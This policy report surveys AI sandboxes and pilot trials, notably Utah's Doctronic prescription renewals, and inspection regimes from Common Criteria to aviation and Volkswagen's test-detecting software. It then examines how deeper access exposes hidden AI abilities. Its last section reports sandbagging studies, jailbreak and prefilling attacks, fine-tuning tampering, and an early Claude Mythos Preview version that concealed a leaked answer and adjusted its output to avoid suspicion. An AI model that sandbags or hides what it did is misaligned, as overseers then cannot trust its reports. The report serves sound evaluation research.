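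In 2025 the FCA added AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first participants. The scheme focuses more on testing methods than on relief from rules. The firm and the regulator work out together what to measure before launch and what to watch afterwards. This approach also suits large banks, which already have licences and little use for a restricted one.

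The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, began a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024. It chose products that each raised a problem the existing device rules handle badly. Lenus Stratify predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse, which raises the question of how much explanation a doctor needs before acting on a prediction. A Philips tool drafts the summary of a radiology report, and SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. Both could produce made-up information. Another project, FAMOS, monitors hospital AI for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. The pilot's findings are mainly about how to test for these problems. Acceptance into the Airlock is not approval, but the trial informs later document reviews by helping the MHRA decide what to ask for in applications.

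### What the EU's AI Act allows

Articles 57 to 61 of the AI Act set out two ways to try an AI system before it goes on the market. The first is a sandbox, and the Act originally required every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed that deadline.

Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, a company that joins a regulatory sandbox agrees a plan with the national authority, which supervises the work and gives guidance on the law. The authority can suspend the tests if they create a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A company that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. At the end, the company receives an exit report, which it can show to a notified body. The notified body must take the report positively into account, so a trial can shorten the later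 document review. Article 58 requires sandboxes to be open to any company that meets published criteria and generally free for small ones. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for certain projects in the public interest and under strict conditions.

The second way, under Article 60, is to test a high-risk system in the real world outside a sandbox. As adopted in 2024, the article covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The company submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules for products on sale. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by another six. Participants must be able to leave at any time, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. Article 61 requires informed consent, with an exception for some police uses.

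Requiring decisions to be reversible is a sensible way to limit harm, and it works well for decisions such as rejecting a job application. Approval of the plan is a weaker safeguard, because the company may treat the authority's silence as approval after 30 days unless national law rules that out. An understaffed authority could therefore be responsible for trials whose plans nobody on its staff has read.

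### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive specific rules for companies that want to test AI products. In the most disputed trial under the law, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and symptoms. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software sends the prescription to the pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Developers usually test software that takes actions like these in an isolated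 environment first. In Utah it serves real patients, and the state controls the risk by deciding when a doctor has to check its work.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

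| Phase | Patients | The doctor's check | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes out | Approval rate, agreement between doctor and AI, technical success |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | Adds patient satisfaction and speed |

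Press reports described a much larger first phase than the signed contract, which sets it at 250 patients in total. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) said much the same. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises an analysis by the health law professor Michelle Mello, matches the contract. The contract's drug list has at least nine categories, so the press version would mean at least 2,250 checked renewals. With 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs, doctors may see a given drug once or not at all before the software starts to renew it alone.

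The contract also sets no pass marks. It lists what Doctronic must measure, but not how often the AI and the doctors must agree before the next phase can start. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase 1 before phase 2 begins, which leaves them to decide what counts as consistent.

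Doctronic's figures for the first five months show why a number would have helped. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if it includes every case in which either doctor found the renewal appropriate. Because only the disagreements got a second review, that review could raise the figure but could not lower it by catching renewals the first doctor had wrongly approved.

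The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well help patients, but the phase 1 results would then describe an older version of the software. TechTarget reports that the state welcomes caution in a new system and is in no rush to reduce it.

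The doctors who produced these figures worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The state receives monthly reports with the number of approvals and refusals, agreement rates, complaints, known harms and a random sample of redacted cases. Doctronic has also promised to log every decision and make the logs available for review. The contract does not give the state a copy of the model to test. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, that an outside team had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit.

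In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the trial. The state refused the next day, arguing that patients were already getting the normal standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for phase 1, but it does not settle who should decide when phase 1 is over, and the board has only an advisory role. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. Seven months into the partnership, the trial was still in phase 1.

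Utah's later agreements have stricter written terms. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state announced three more medical trials and a plan to use third-party evaluators. One participant, Nolla Health, has an app that prescribes acne creams and gels from photographs of the patient's face. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two doctors check every prescription at first. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no missed "hard stops" (patients who must not have the drug), and the state's approval. The 95% threshold is only useful if the state's terms also specify how to calculate the agreement rate, since Doctronic would fail it with the 91% figure and pass with the 97% one.

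### Rare harms and small trials

A trial with a clear pass mark can still include too few cases to rule out uncommon harms. If a trial of *n* people finds no instance of some harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 250 patients in Utah, that limit is 1.2%, or one patient in 83. For a phase 3 drug trial in which 3,000 people take the drug, it is one in 1,000. About three times out of four, a trial of that size would find no case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000.

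Nolla's rule about hard stops has a similar weakness. The first stage involves 100 patients, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, and most of them will presumably be suitable for the cream. If ten are not, and the app catches all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of such patients in the long run. The developer could fill this gap without waiting for more patients by running the app on a few hundred invented or past cases that should trigger a refusal.

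Doctors have long known about this problem, and their main response is to keep monitoring drugs after approval. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who took it than among those on a placebo. By then, millions of people had used the drug. Heart attacks are common enough in older patients that individual doctors had little reason to blame the pills.

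How well later monitoring works depends on how much of the product's use reviewers check. Suppose Doctronic's AI reaches phase 3 and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals, or ten in 10,000. If doctors review a random 10% of those renewals, they have about a 35% chance of missing all ten mistakes. If they review 5%, the chance is about 60%. Complaints from patients and pharmacists will catch some of the mistakes the doctors miss. It would be better to review a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs, such as blood thinners, and a smaller share for vitamin supplements, both of which are on Doctronic's list.

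### Do sandboxes favour the firms inside them?

A place in a sandbox can help a firm raise money. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, a study of British financial start-ups, Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox than comparable firms outside it. They attribute this to investors knowing more about the firms and to lower regulatory costs. Competitors might describe it as a seal of approval that the regulator never meant to give. Utah tries to prevent this by stating in its contract that the trial is not an endorsement and by barring Doctronic from mentioning it in advertising without permission. Doctronic probably got the publicity anyway, through news coverage.

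Open entry is a better remedy, and the AI Act requires it. Regulators can also help firms outside the sandbox by publishing what they learned. Utah has put its contract with Doctronic and summaries of the results online, which is how outsiders can see that the pass marks are missing.

The complaint that sandboxes lower standards is partly true, because the state agrees not to enforce certain rules. In Utah the relief is narrow. The state will not punish Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a medical licence, but federal law still applies and injured patients can still sue, although a right to sue does not prevent the injury. Whether standards fall depends largely on what the state requires instead. A doctor's check on every case is a fair substitute for a licence, but checking one case in twenty is a much weaker safeguard, and Utah does not yet have the evidence to judge whether it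 is enough.

### Staged release of the strongest AI models

AI developers also stage their releases, but they mostly set the terms themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to a selected group instead of the public. The group included large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. This was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had an equally capable tool.

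Anthropic had restricted who could use its model at all, but OpenAI mainly restricted what most users could do with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September 2026. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It held back the most dangerous abilities for longer. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

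Both companies chose their own first users and made their own plans for admitting more. Officials can privately pressure a developer, but no American statute required either company to meet a standard set by an outsider before it widened access. Nolla, by contrast, needs Utah's permission to move from its first hundred acne patients to the next stage.

An outside pass mark would help, but it would have to be based on something other than the first stage's results. Doctronic's first 250 patients are probably much like its next 1,000, so their results are a fair guide to later ones. The first users of Mythos Preview, however, were security teams that Anthropic picked because it trusted them. A month without incidents among such users is reassuring about outages and ordinary mistakes, but it is almost no evidence of what criminals would do with the model. Waiting longer would not fix this, because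 the first stage excludes the people of most concern. To learn before release what those people could do, someone has to try to misuse the model as they would, with at least as much time and access as a real attacker could get.

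## How do aviation, security certification and other fields set the depth of inspection?

Laboratories that test security products have long had to decide how strong an attacker to imitate. Under Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems, a developer that wants its product tested against stronger attackers must hand over more of the design. Inspectors in other fields look deeper for other reasons. Aviation regulators concentrate on the parts of an aircraft where a missed fault is both likely and dangerous. Gambling laboratories routinely read the source code of slot machines, and the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants all year. Car regulators rarely looked at engine software until outsiders found that some diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

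### Common Criteria and the strength of the attacker

To get a certificate, a developer writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the functions that resist them. The developer then pays a licensed laboratory to check the product against the security target. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven standard depths of checking, called evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each level includes nearly everything from the one before.

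| Level | What the evaluator newly receives or does | Attacker the product has to resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | The product as customers get it, its manuals and a basic specification; the developer need not help | Someone using publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2, structurally tested | A basic design and the developer's test results | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | A fuller design, wider test coverage, and evidence that nobody could easily tamper with the product during development | Basic |
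| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The design of each module, and source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | A design in a notation with strict rules, and code with a clear structure | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified | A mathematical model of chosen security rules, and a complete map from the design to the code | High |
| EAL7, formally verified | A mathematical specification of the design; the evaluator confirms all the developer's test results instead of a sample | High |

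EAL4 is the lowest level that requires source code. Common Criteria (2024) calls it the "implementation representation" and defines this as the least abstract version of the security functions, the one from which the developer builds them. The developer has to provide it for all the security functions, but at EAL4 the evaluators need to study only part of it.

EAL4 is probably also the highest level that a developer can afford to apply to an existing product. A developer usually has to design a product for EAL5 or above from the start. EAL7 is practical only for products with a small, narrow security function.

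These levels measure how thoroughly the laboratory checked the developer's claims, not how much the developer claimed, so buyers can easily misread them. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but the requirements for that certificate assumed cooperative users and only casual attempts to break in. The evaluators saw source code, but they checked the system against weaker attacks than a computer on the internet faces.

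Laboratories with deep access can also miss a flaw in the function they are checking. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that a software library in Infineon's security chips generated encryption keys that an attacker could break. Laboratories had certified chips with this library at EAL5 and above. The researchers found the flaw without source code, by analyzing statistical patterns in the keys. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

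### From assurance levels to fixed profiles

Two firewalls certified at EAL4 may have passed quite different checks if each developer wrote its own security target. Evaluations at that level were also slow and expensive, and laboratories sometimes judged the same evidence differently. Many schemes therefore moved to protection profiles, which set common requirements for one type of product. The American scheme now evaluates commercial products against these profiles instead of EALs. In 2014, the countries that recognise one another's certificates lowered the general limit for recognition from EAL4 to EAL2, with an exception for products that follow a profile they developed together.

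The 2022 edition of Common Criteria also formalised "exact conformance", which bars an evaluation from going beyond the scope of the profile. This makes results easier to compare. The tests have become more specific, but evaluators often have shallower access than before. Many profiles don't require source code, and a laboratory that becomes suspicious of a product cannot add a source-code review to the certified evaluation.

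The EU's own scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. It is voluntary and has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how strong an attacker the evaluators simulate. The high level requires at least the vulnerability analysis used in EAL4, for which evaluators need source code. Only a national authority, or a body it authorises, can issue a high-level certificate.

### How European aviation regulators choose what to check

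The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cannot check every calculation behind a new airliner. *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, part of its rules and guidance, sets out how the agency chooses what to check. The manufacturer divides its evidence into groups, such as all the evidence on one flight-control function, and proposes how closely EASA should look at each, but EASA makes the decision.

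EASA first estimates how likely it is that a failure to meet the rules has gone unnoticed. This depends on whether the design or testing method is new, whether it is complex, and how well the company has performed before. EASA then classes the group as critical if such a failure could seriously affect safety. It combines the likelihood and the criticality into a risk class from 1 to 4.

| The company's record | Neither new nor complex | New or complex | New and complex |
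|---|---|---|---|
| High | Class 1 | Class 2 if critical, otherwise 1 | Class 3 if critical, otherwise 2 |
| Medium | Class 2 if critical, otherwise 1 | Class 3 if critical, otherwise 2 | Class 4 if critical, otherwise 3 |
| Low or unknown | Class 3 if critical, otherwise 2 | Class 4 if critical, otherwise 3 | Class 4 if critical, otherwise 3 |

In class 1, EASA normally leaves the checking to the company. In class 2, it reads a small part of the data and attends few or no tests. In class 3, it reads a large amount of data and attends some tests. In class 4, it also interprets the test results in detail and attends many of the tests.

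A technology counts as new if it is new to the company, even if competitors have used it for years. EASA treats a company with no known record like one with a poor record. EASA (2019) adds non-binding criteria for particular technical areas. The company proposes the class, but EASA can change it when it learns something that affects the risk, and it may review any compliance data regardless of the class.

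For aircraft software, manufacturers usually follow an industry standard called DO-178C, which sets five levels according to the worst thing a software failure could do to the aircraft. Regulators commonly review the work at four points. They read the company's plans before it writes much code, so a reviewer can object to the test plan while it is still easy to change. During development, they take a sample of requirements and trace each one through the design to the source code. Later they check the tests, and finally the finished version and its known faults.

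### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates even more of its checking to manufacturers. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) notes that the aircraft had two such sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on only one.

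Boeing employees known as authorized representatives did certification work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA's involvement in MCAS was limited. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international panel found the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the 737 Max, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

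The FAA's understanding of MCAS depended heavily on how Boeing described it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, describes a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to present it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function. An authorized representative, who was supposed to put the FAA's interests first, agreed to the plan.

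Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA by name and called it new. That may be true, but the international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the information reached disconnected groups within the FAA in fragments. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), also describes how MCAS changed during development from a fairly harmless system for high-speed turns into a much more aggressive one that also worked at low speed.

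Boeing also withheld a simulator result. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes pilots will react within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler noted that no rule required Boeing to share the result. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about when MCAS could operate. A jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

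The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight control software, until after the first crash. Part of the problem was that the MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the rules allowed Boeing to focus on what it had changed. A review panel found that this worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects. Medical device review has a similar problem with long chains of predicates, the earlier devices to which new ones are compared.

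EASA's current table shows how much a company's description can affect the depth of inspection. Suppose a manufacturer with an excellent record presents a complex program as part of an existing function and treats its failure as non-critical. The program falls into class 1, so EASA would normally check nothing. If the same manufacturer presents it as new and critical, it falls into class 3. EASA has a right to see all the data, but this helps only if its staff have a reason to ask for it. In December 2020, Congress required American manufacturers to disclose more, including information about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

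More information would not have solved every problem. FAA managers approved the MAX's rudder cables, which debris from a broken engine could cut, against the advice of at least 18 FAA staff. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions when the FAA later tested whether the MAX could return to service. Whistleblowers told the committee that oversight offices were still short of staff and that people doing delegated work were still at risk of undue pressure.

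### Volkswagen's laboratory test and the road

Before 2015, car regulators mainly measured exhaust emissions. A technician drove the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a sequence of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance. American rules required manufacturers to disclose software that weakened the emission controls, but regulators did not routinely read the code to check that they had.

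Volkswagen wrote engine software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering wheel position helps reveal a test because a car on rollers does not need to be steered. When these signals matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. At other times it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

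The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The results, published in 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American emissions limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it. California's regulator investigated, and a recall by Volkswagen did not fix the problem. When regulators refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

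The road measurements revealed a discrepancy but did not show why the cars polluted. Regulators asked about the discrepancy and got an answer because they had the power to refuse approval. Security researchers later found the relevant code in the engine software, but by then they knew what to look for.

EU law added both road tests and access to software. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on public roads, measured with portable equipment. The route and traffic vary, so software cannot recognise the test just by matching a fixed sequence of speeds, although the rules still limit conditions such as temperature and trip length. The first binding road limit for diesel cars was 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and the EU later tightened it.

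Vehicle manufacturers must explain to the approval authority any software strategy that changes emissions. A regulation that has applied since September 2020 gives authorities and their test laboratories access to the software and algorithms they consider necessary. It also requires each country to check cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the previous year.

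### Reading all the code: slot machines and voting systems

Before a slot machine can go into an American casino, its manufacturer generally has to give the source code to a state laboratory or an approved private one and pay for the review, even if no one has found a discrepancy. The laboratory looks for hidden functions and tests the random number generator. It also compiles the source code itself and records a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. An inspector on the casino floor can then use the hash to check whether a machine is running the approved version.

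The laboratory can also calculate what the machine will do over time. Suppose a game costs $1 to play, pays $5 with a probability of 0.1 and pays $40 with a probability of 0.01. Its average return is:

0.1 × $5 + 0.01 × $40 = $0.90

The player gets back 90 cents per dollar in the long run, and Nevada requires a return of at least 75 cents. Inspection works well here because the rules are precise, the program has a narrow purpose, and the code determines the odds. The approved version also stays the same until the manufacturer submits a new one.

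Inspectors can themselves compromise the systems they check. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a technician at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, altered the board's testing equipment so that it put cheating code into the machines he checked.

US voting systems go through a similar review. The federal Election Assistance Commission accredits laboratories, which examine the source code and build the approved version from it. Manufacturers pay for the review. Federal certification is voluntary, but many states require all or part of it.

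Code review has been less reliable for voting systems than for slot machines, partly because voting systems have more parts and more people handle them. In 2007, California asked university researchers to re-examine certified systems from three manufacturers. They had access to the source code but only a few weeks to work, and they found serious security flaws in all three systems. California withdrew its approval and allowed the systems back only under stricter conditions.

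The 2021 federal guidelines for voting systems rely less on finding every flaw. They require that a software error must not be able to change an election's result undetectably. In practice this usually means a paper ballot, which officials can count by hand and compare with the machine's total, even if nobody can explain the machine's mistake.

### Inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each operating site. Federal rules require the operator to give the inspectors an office and, once they comply with the plant's security and radiation rules, the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch maintenance, read internal fault reports and attend meetings. Unlike a visitor who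 comes once a year, they can follow up on a fault report the same day.

Bank inspection similarly depends on the bank's size. American law generally requires a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition, but supervisors assign permanent teams to the largest banks. Examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank that shows examiners confidential legal advice keeps the right to withhold it from others, so it has one less reason to withhold it from examiners.

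Neither arrangement guarantees that inspectors will find a problem or act on it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, but it had let the operator postpone a shutdown for inspection. The NRC's inspector general found that the cost to the operator had influenced that decision. The operator had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid.

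JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, although one of its regulators had about 65 examiners on site. A Senate investigation found that the bank had not given the regulator important information about the trades. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, supervisors had information but were slow to act on it. The Federal Reserve's review counted 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as at comparable banks.

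These failures raise the suspicion of capture, in which inspectors come to serve the interests of those they inspect. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve commissioned a report from the finance professor David Beim, and staff he interviewed described a culture of deference to banks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, later released recordings of colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account.

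The wider evidence is mixed. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more regulators moved to banks in periods of strict enforcement. This fits better with banks hiring people who understand difficult rules than with examiners going easy on banks in the hope of a job. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that savings institutions took more risks after the federal office that oversaw them moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost many of its supervisors. Having too few supervisors seems to be worse than having imperfect ones. To limit capture, the NRC has traditionally moved resident inspectors after about seven years, and senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

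### What carries over to AI models

| Regime | What triggers deeper access | What inspectors see | Who pays | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A stronger attacker, or the product's profile | From the manuals at EAL1 to source code at EAL4 and mathematical models at EAL6 | Developer | Weak keys from certified Infineon chips |
| Aviation | New or complex design, serious consequences, weak company record | Compliance data, tests, samples of code | Manufacturer, through EASA's fees; in the US, taxpayers fund the FAA and manufacturers pay delegated staff | Boeing 737 MAX |
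| EU car emissions | An authority's request, often after odd measurements | Laboratory and road results, emission strategies, software if needed | Manufacturer for approval; public authorities for many later checks | Volkswagen's test recognition |
| Gambling machines | None; full review is routine | All relevant source code and the compiled program | Manufacturer | Ronald Harris's altered test equipment |
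| US voting systems | None once a manufacturer seeks certification | Source code, equipment, test results | Manufacturer | Flaws that California found in certified systems |
| US nuclear plants | Constant presence, with extra inspections after problems | The plant, its records and its staff | Operators, mostly through fees | Davis-Besse |
| US banks | Size and condition of the bank | Accounts, internal records, officers | Largely banks, through fees | JPMorgan Chase's 2012 losses; Silicon Valley Bank |

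A gambling laboratory can predict a slot machine's behaviour from its code. A language model's code is fairly short and mostly performs arithmetic on billions of weights. The model's behaviour depends on those weights, which nobody can read as a programmer reads code. A code review could still show how a filter works or what the system records, but not whether the model would help with a pathogen. The mathematical proofs of EAL7 are even less feasible, because they compare a product with a precise design, and nobody has such a design for a language model's knowledge.

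Fingerprints carry over better to AI models. A developer could record a hash of the weights that outsiders tested, so that a later check could show whether the released model was the same. The hash would have to cover the system prompt and filters too. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm what the developer's servers were running.

The paper ballot is a useful precedent for tasks whose results people can check independently. If an AI system writes a program, the user can test the program without understanding the system. But such a check cannot reveal a dangerous ability that the model has not yet used. The equivalent of a road test, comparing a model's behaviour under test with its behaviour in ordinary use, has a similar limit. It could expose a model that recognises tests, but only for behaviour that ordinary use brings out.

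EASA's approach usefully accounts for novelty and a company's record, but it relies on dividing an aircraft into parts. Developers cannot divide a neural network in the same way, and further training for one skill can change behaviour elsewhere, so they have little basis for exempting the "unchanged" parts of a model from testing. By EASA's criteria, a leading new AI model would usually be novel and complex. If its failure could be critical, even a developer with an excellent record would be in class 3.

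AI evaluators may also be in the FAA's position, relying on a company's description with no way to know what it leaves out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors rely more on what the company provides at their lower assurance levels. In their view, auditors could rule out major deception only at the highest level, which is technically and organisationally infeasible for now. A duty to disclose unfavourable test results, such as Boeing's ten-second simulator run, would need no new technology.

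Embedded AI evaluators would face the same pressures as resident inspectors. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want alternatives to having the company pay. But inspected companies commonly pay in the other regimes, and nuclear plant operators pay fees set by a regulator they cannot replace. A company's power to choose its inspector is probably a bigger problem than the fact that it pays for the inspection.

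For deliberate misuse, the attacker's strength is the most useful trigger to borrow for deeper inspection, because a developer and an evaluator can agree on it before they have test results. A developer that claims its safeguards will stop a well-funded criminal group would have to give evaluators more access than one that claims only to stop casual users. Fixed profiles would make such claims easier to compare between developers. But adopting the rule of exact conformance would be a mistake, because evaluators need permission to investigate a dangerous ability they find that nobody had listed.

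## What does deeper access reveal that questions and answers do not?

To measure what deeper access adds, researchers plant a secret in a model and see which methods find it. Because they know the secret, they can count successes and false alarms. Most of these experiments use openly available models that are weaker than the leading closed ones, so the results are only a rough guide to what deeper access would reveal in the leading models. In these experiments, evaluators did best when they could change a model and test it again. Reading the model's internal states also helped, but less reliably.

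### From the public product to the visible reasoning

An evaluator can measure how much dangerous help the safeguards stop by comparing the public product with a reduced-mitigation version. If the product gives dangerous help in 2 of 1,000 attempts and the reduced-mitigation version gives it in 600, the safeguards are stopping nearly all of it, and anyone who gets past them will have a model that can give that help.

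Charnock and colleagues warn about developers reporting only the results with safeguards on. This makes a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards. They add that limits on the number of requests per customer may leave an evaluator of the public product with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

Even a helpful-only model can sandbag, or conceal an ability during a test, because it can do so without refusing anything. A model that answers every question about pathogens, but answers badly, would look ignorant. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues trained models to sandbag and then trained them again not to refuse. The second round of training recovered none of the hidden performance.

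The chain of thought can reveal a decision that the final answer does not show. Anthropic describes such a case in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published with the model. An early version had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote too broad a search query, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without mentioning the leak. It also widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

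An evaluator who saw only the answer would have found a good estimate with a sensible margin of error. The reasoning text had already revealed the cover-up when Anthropic examined the model's internal states, which suggested that the broad query had been an accident. The company has not observed this behaviour in the final version.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities give the likelihood of a rare reply without thousands of samples, and they can also show why it is rare. Suppose two models could each give the same dangerous four-token reply. The table gives the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

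| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Whole reply (the four multiplied together) | about 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Both models give the reply about once in 10,000 attempts, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart by sampling. But Model A almost never starts the reply, and once it has started, it finishes about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). It can probably produce the answer but has been trained not to start it. Model B appears to produce the reply by chance. Some interfaces let the user write the first words of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. An attacker who prefilled the first token would get the dangerous reply from Model A about half the time, and from Model B about once in 1,000 attempts.

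Token probabilities also make ordinary test scores more precise, because evaluators can calculate the model's expected score instead of estimating it from sampled answers. For example, a model might have a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on a 100-question multiple-choice test. If the evaluator samples one answer per question, chance alone will often move the score by 4 or 5 points. An evaluator who can see the probabilities of the correct answers can average them to get 30% directly.

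This works less well for models that reason at length before answering. The probability of their final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so the evaluator still has to sample many chains of thought.

### Fine-tuning and the limits of prompting

Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it. Evaluators who can only prompt a model have to find a way past the suppression, while those who can fine-tune it can weaken the suppression directly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes.

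The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to erase particular knowledge. They targeted biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. With versions saved at different points in the training and one existing model, they had 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six tampering attacks, which changed the model's activations or weights.

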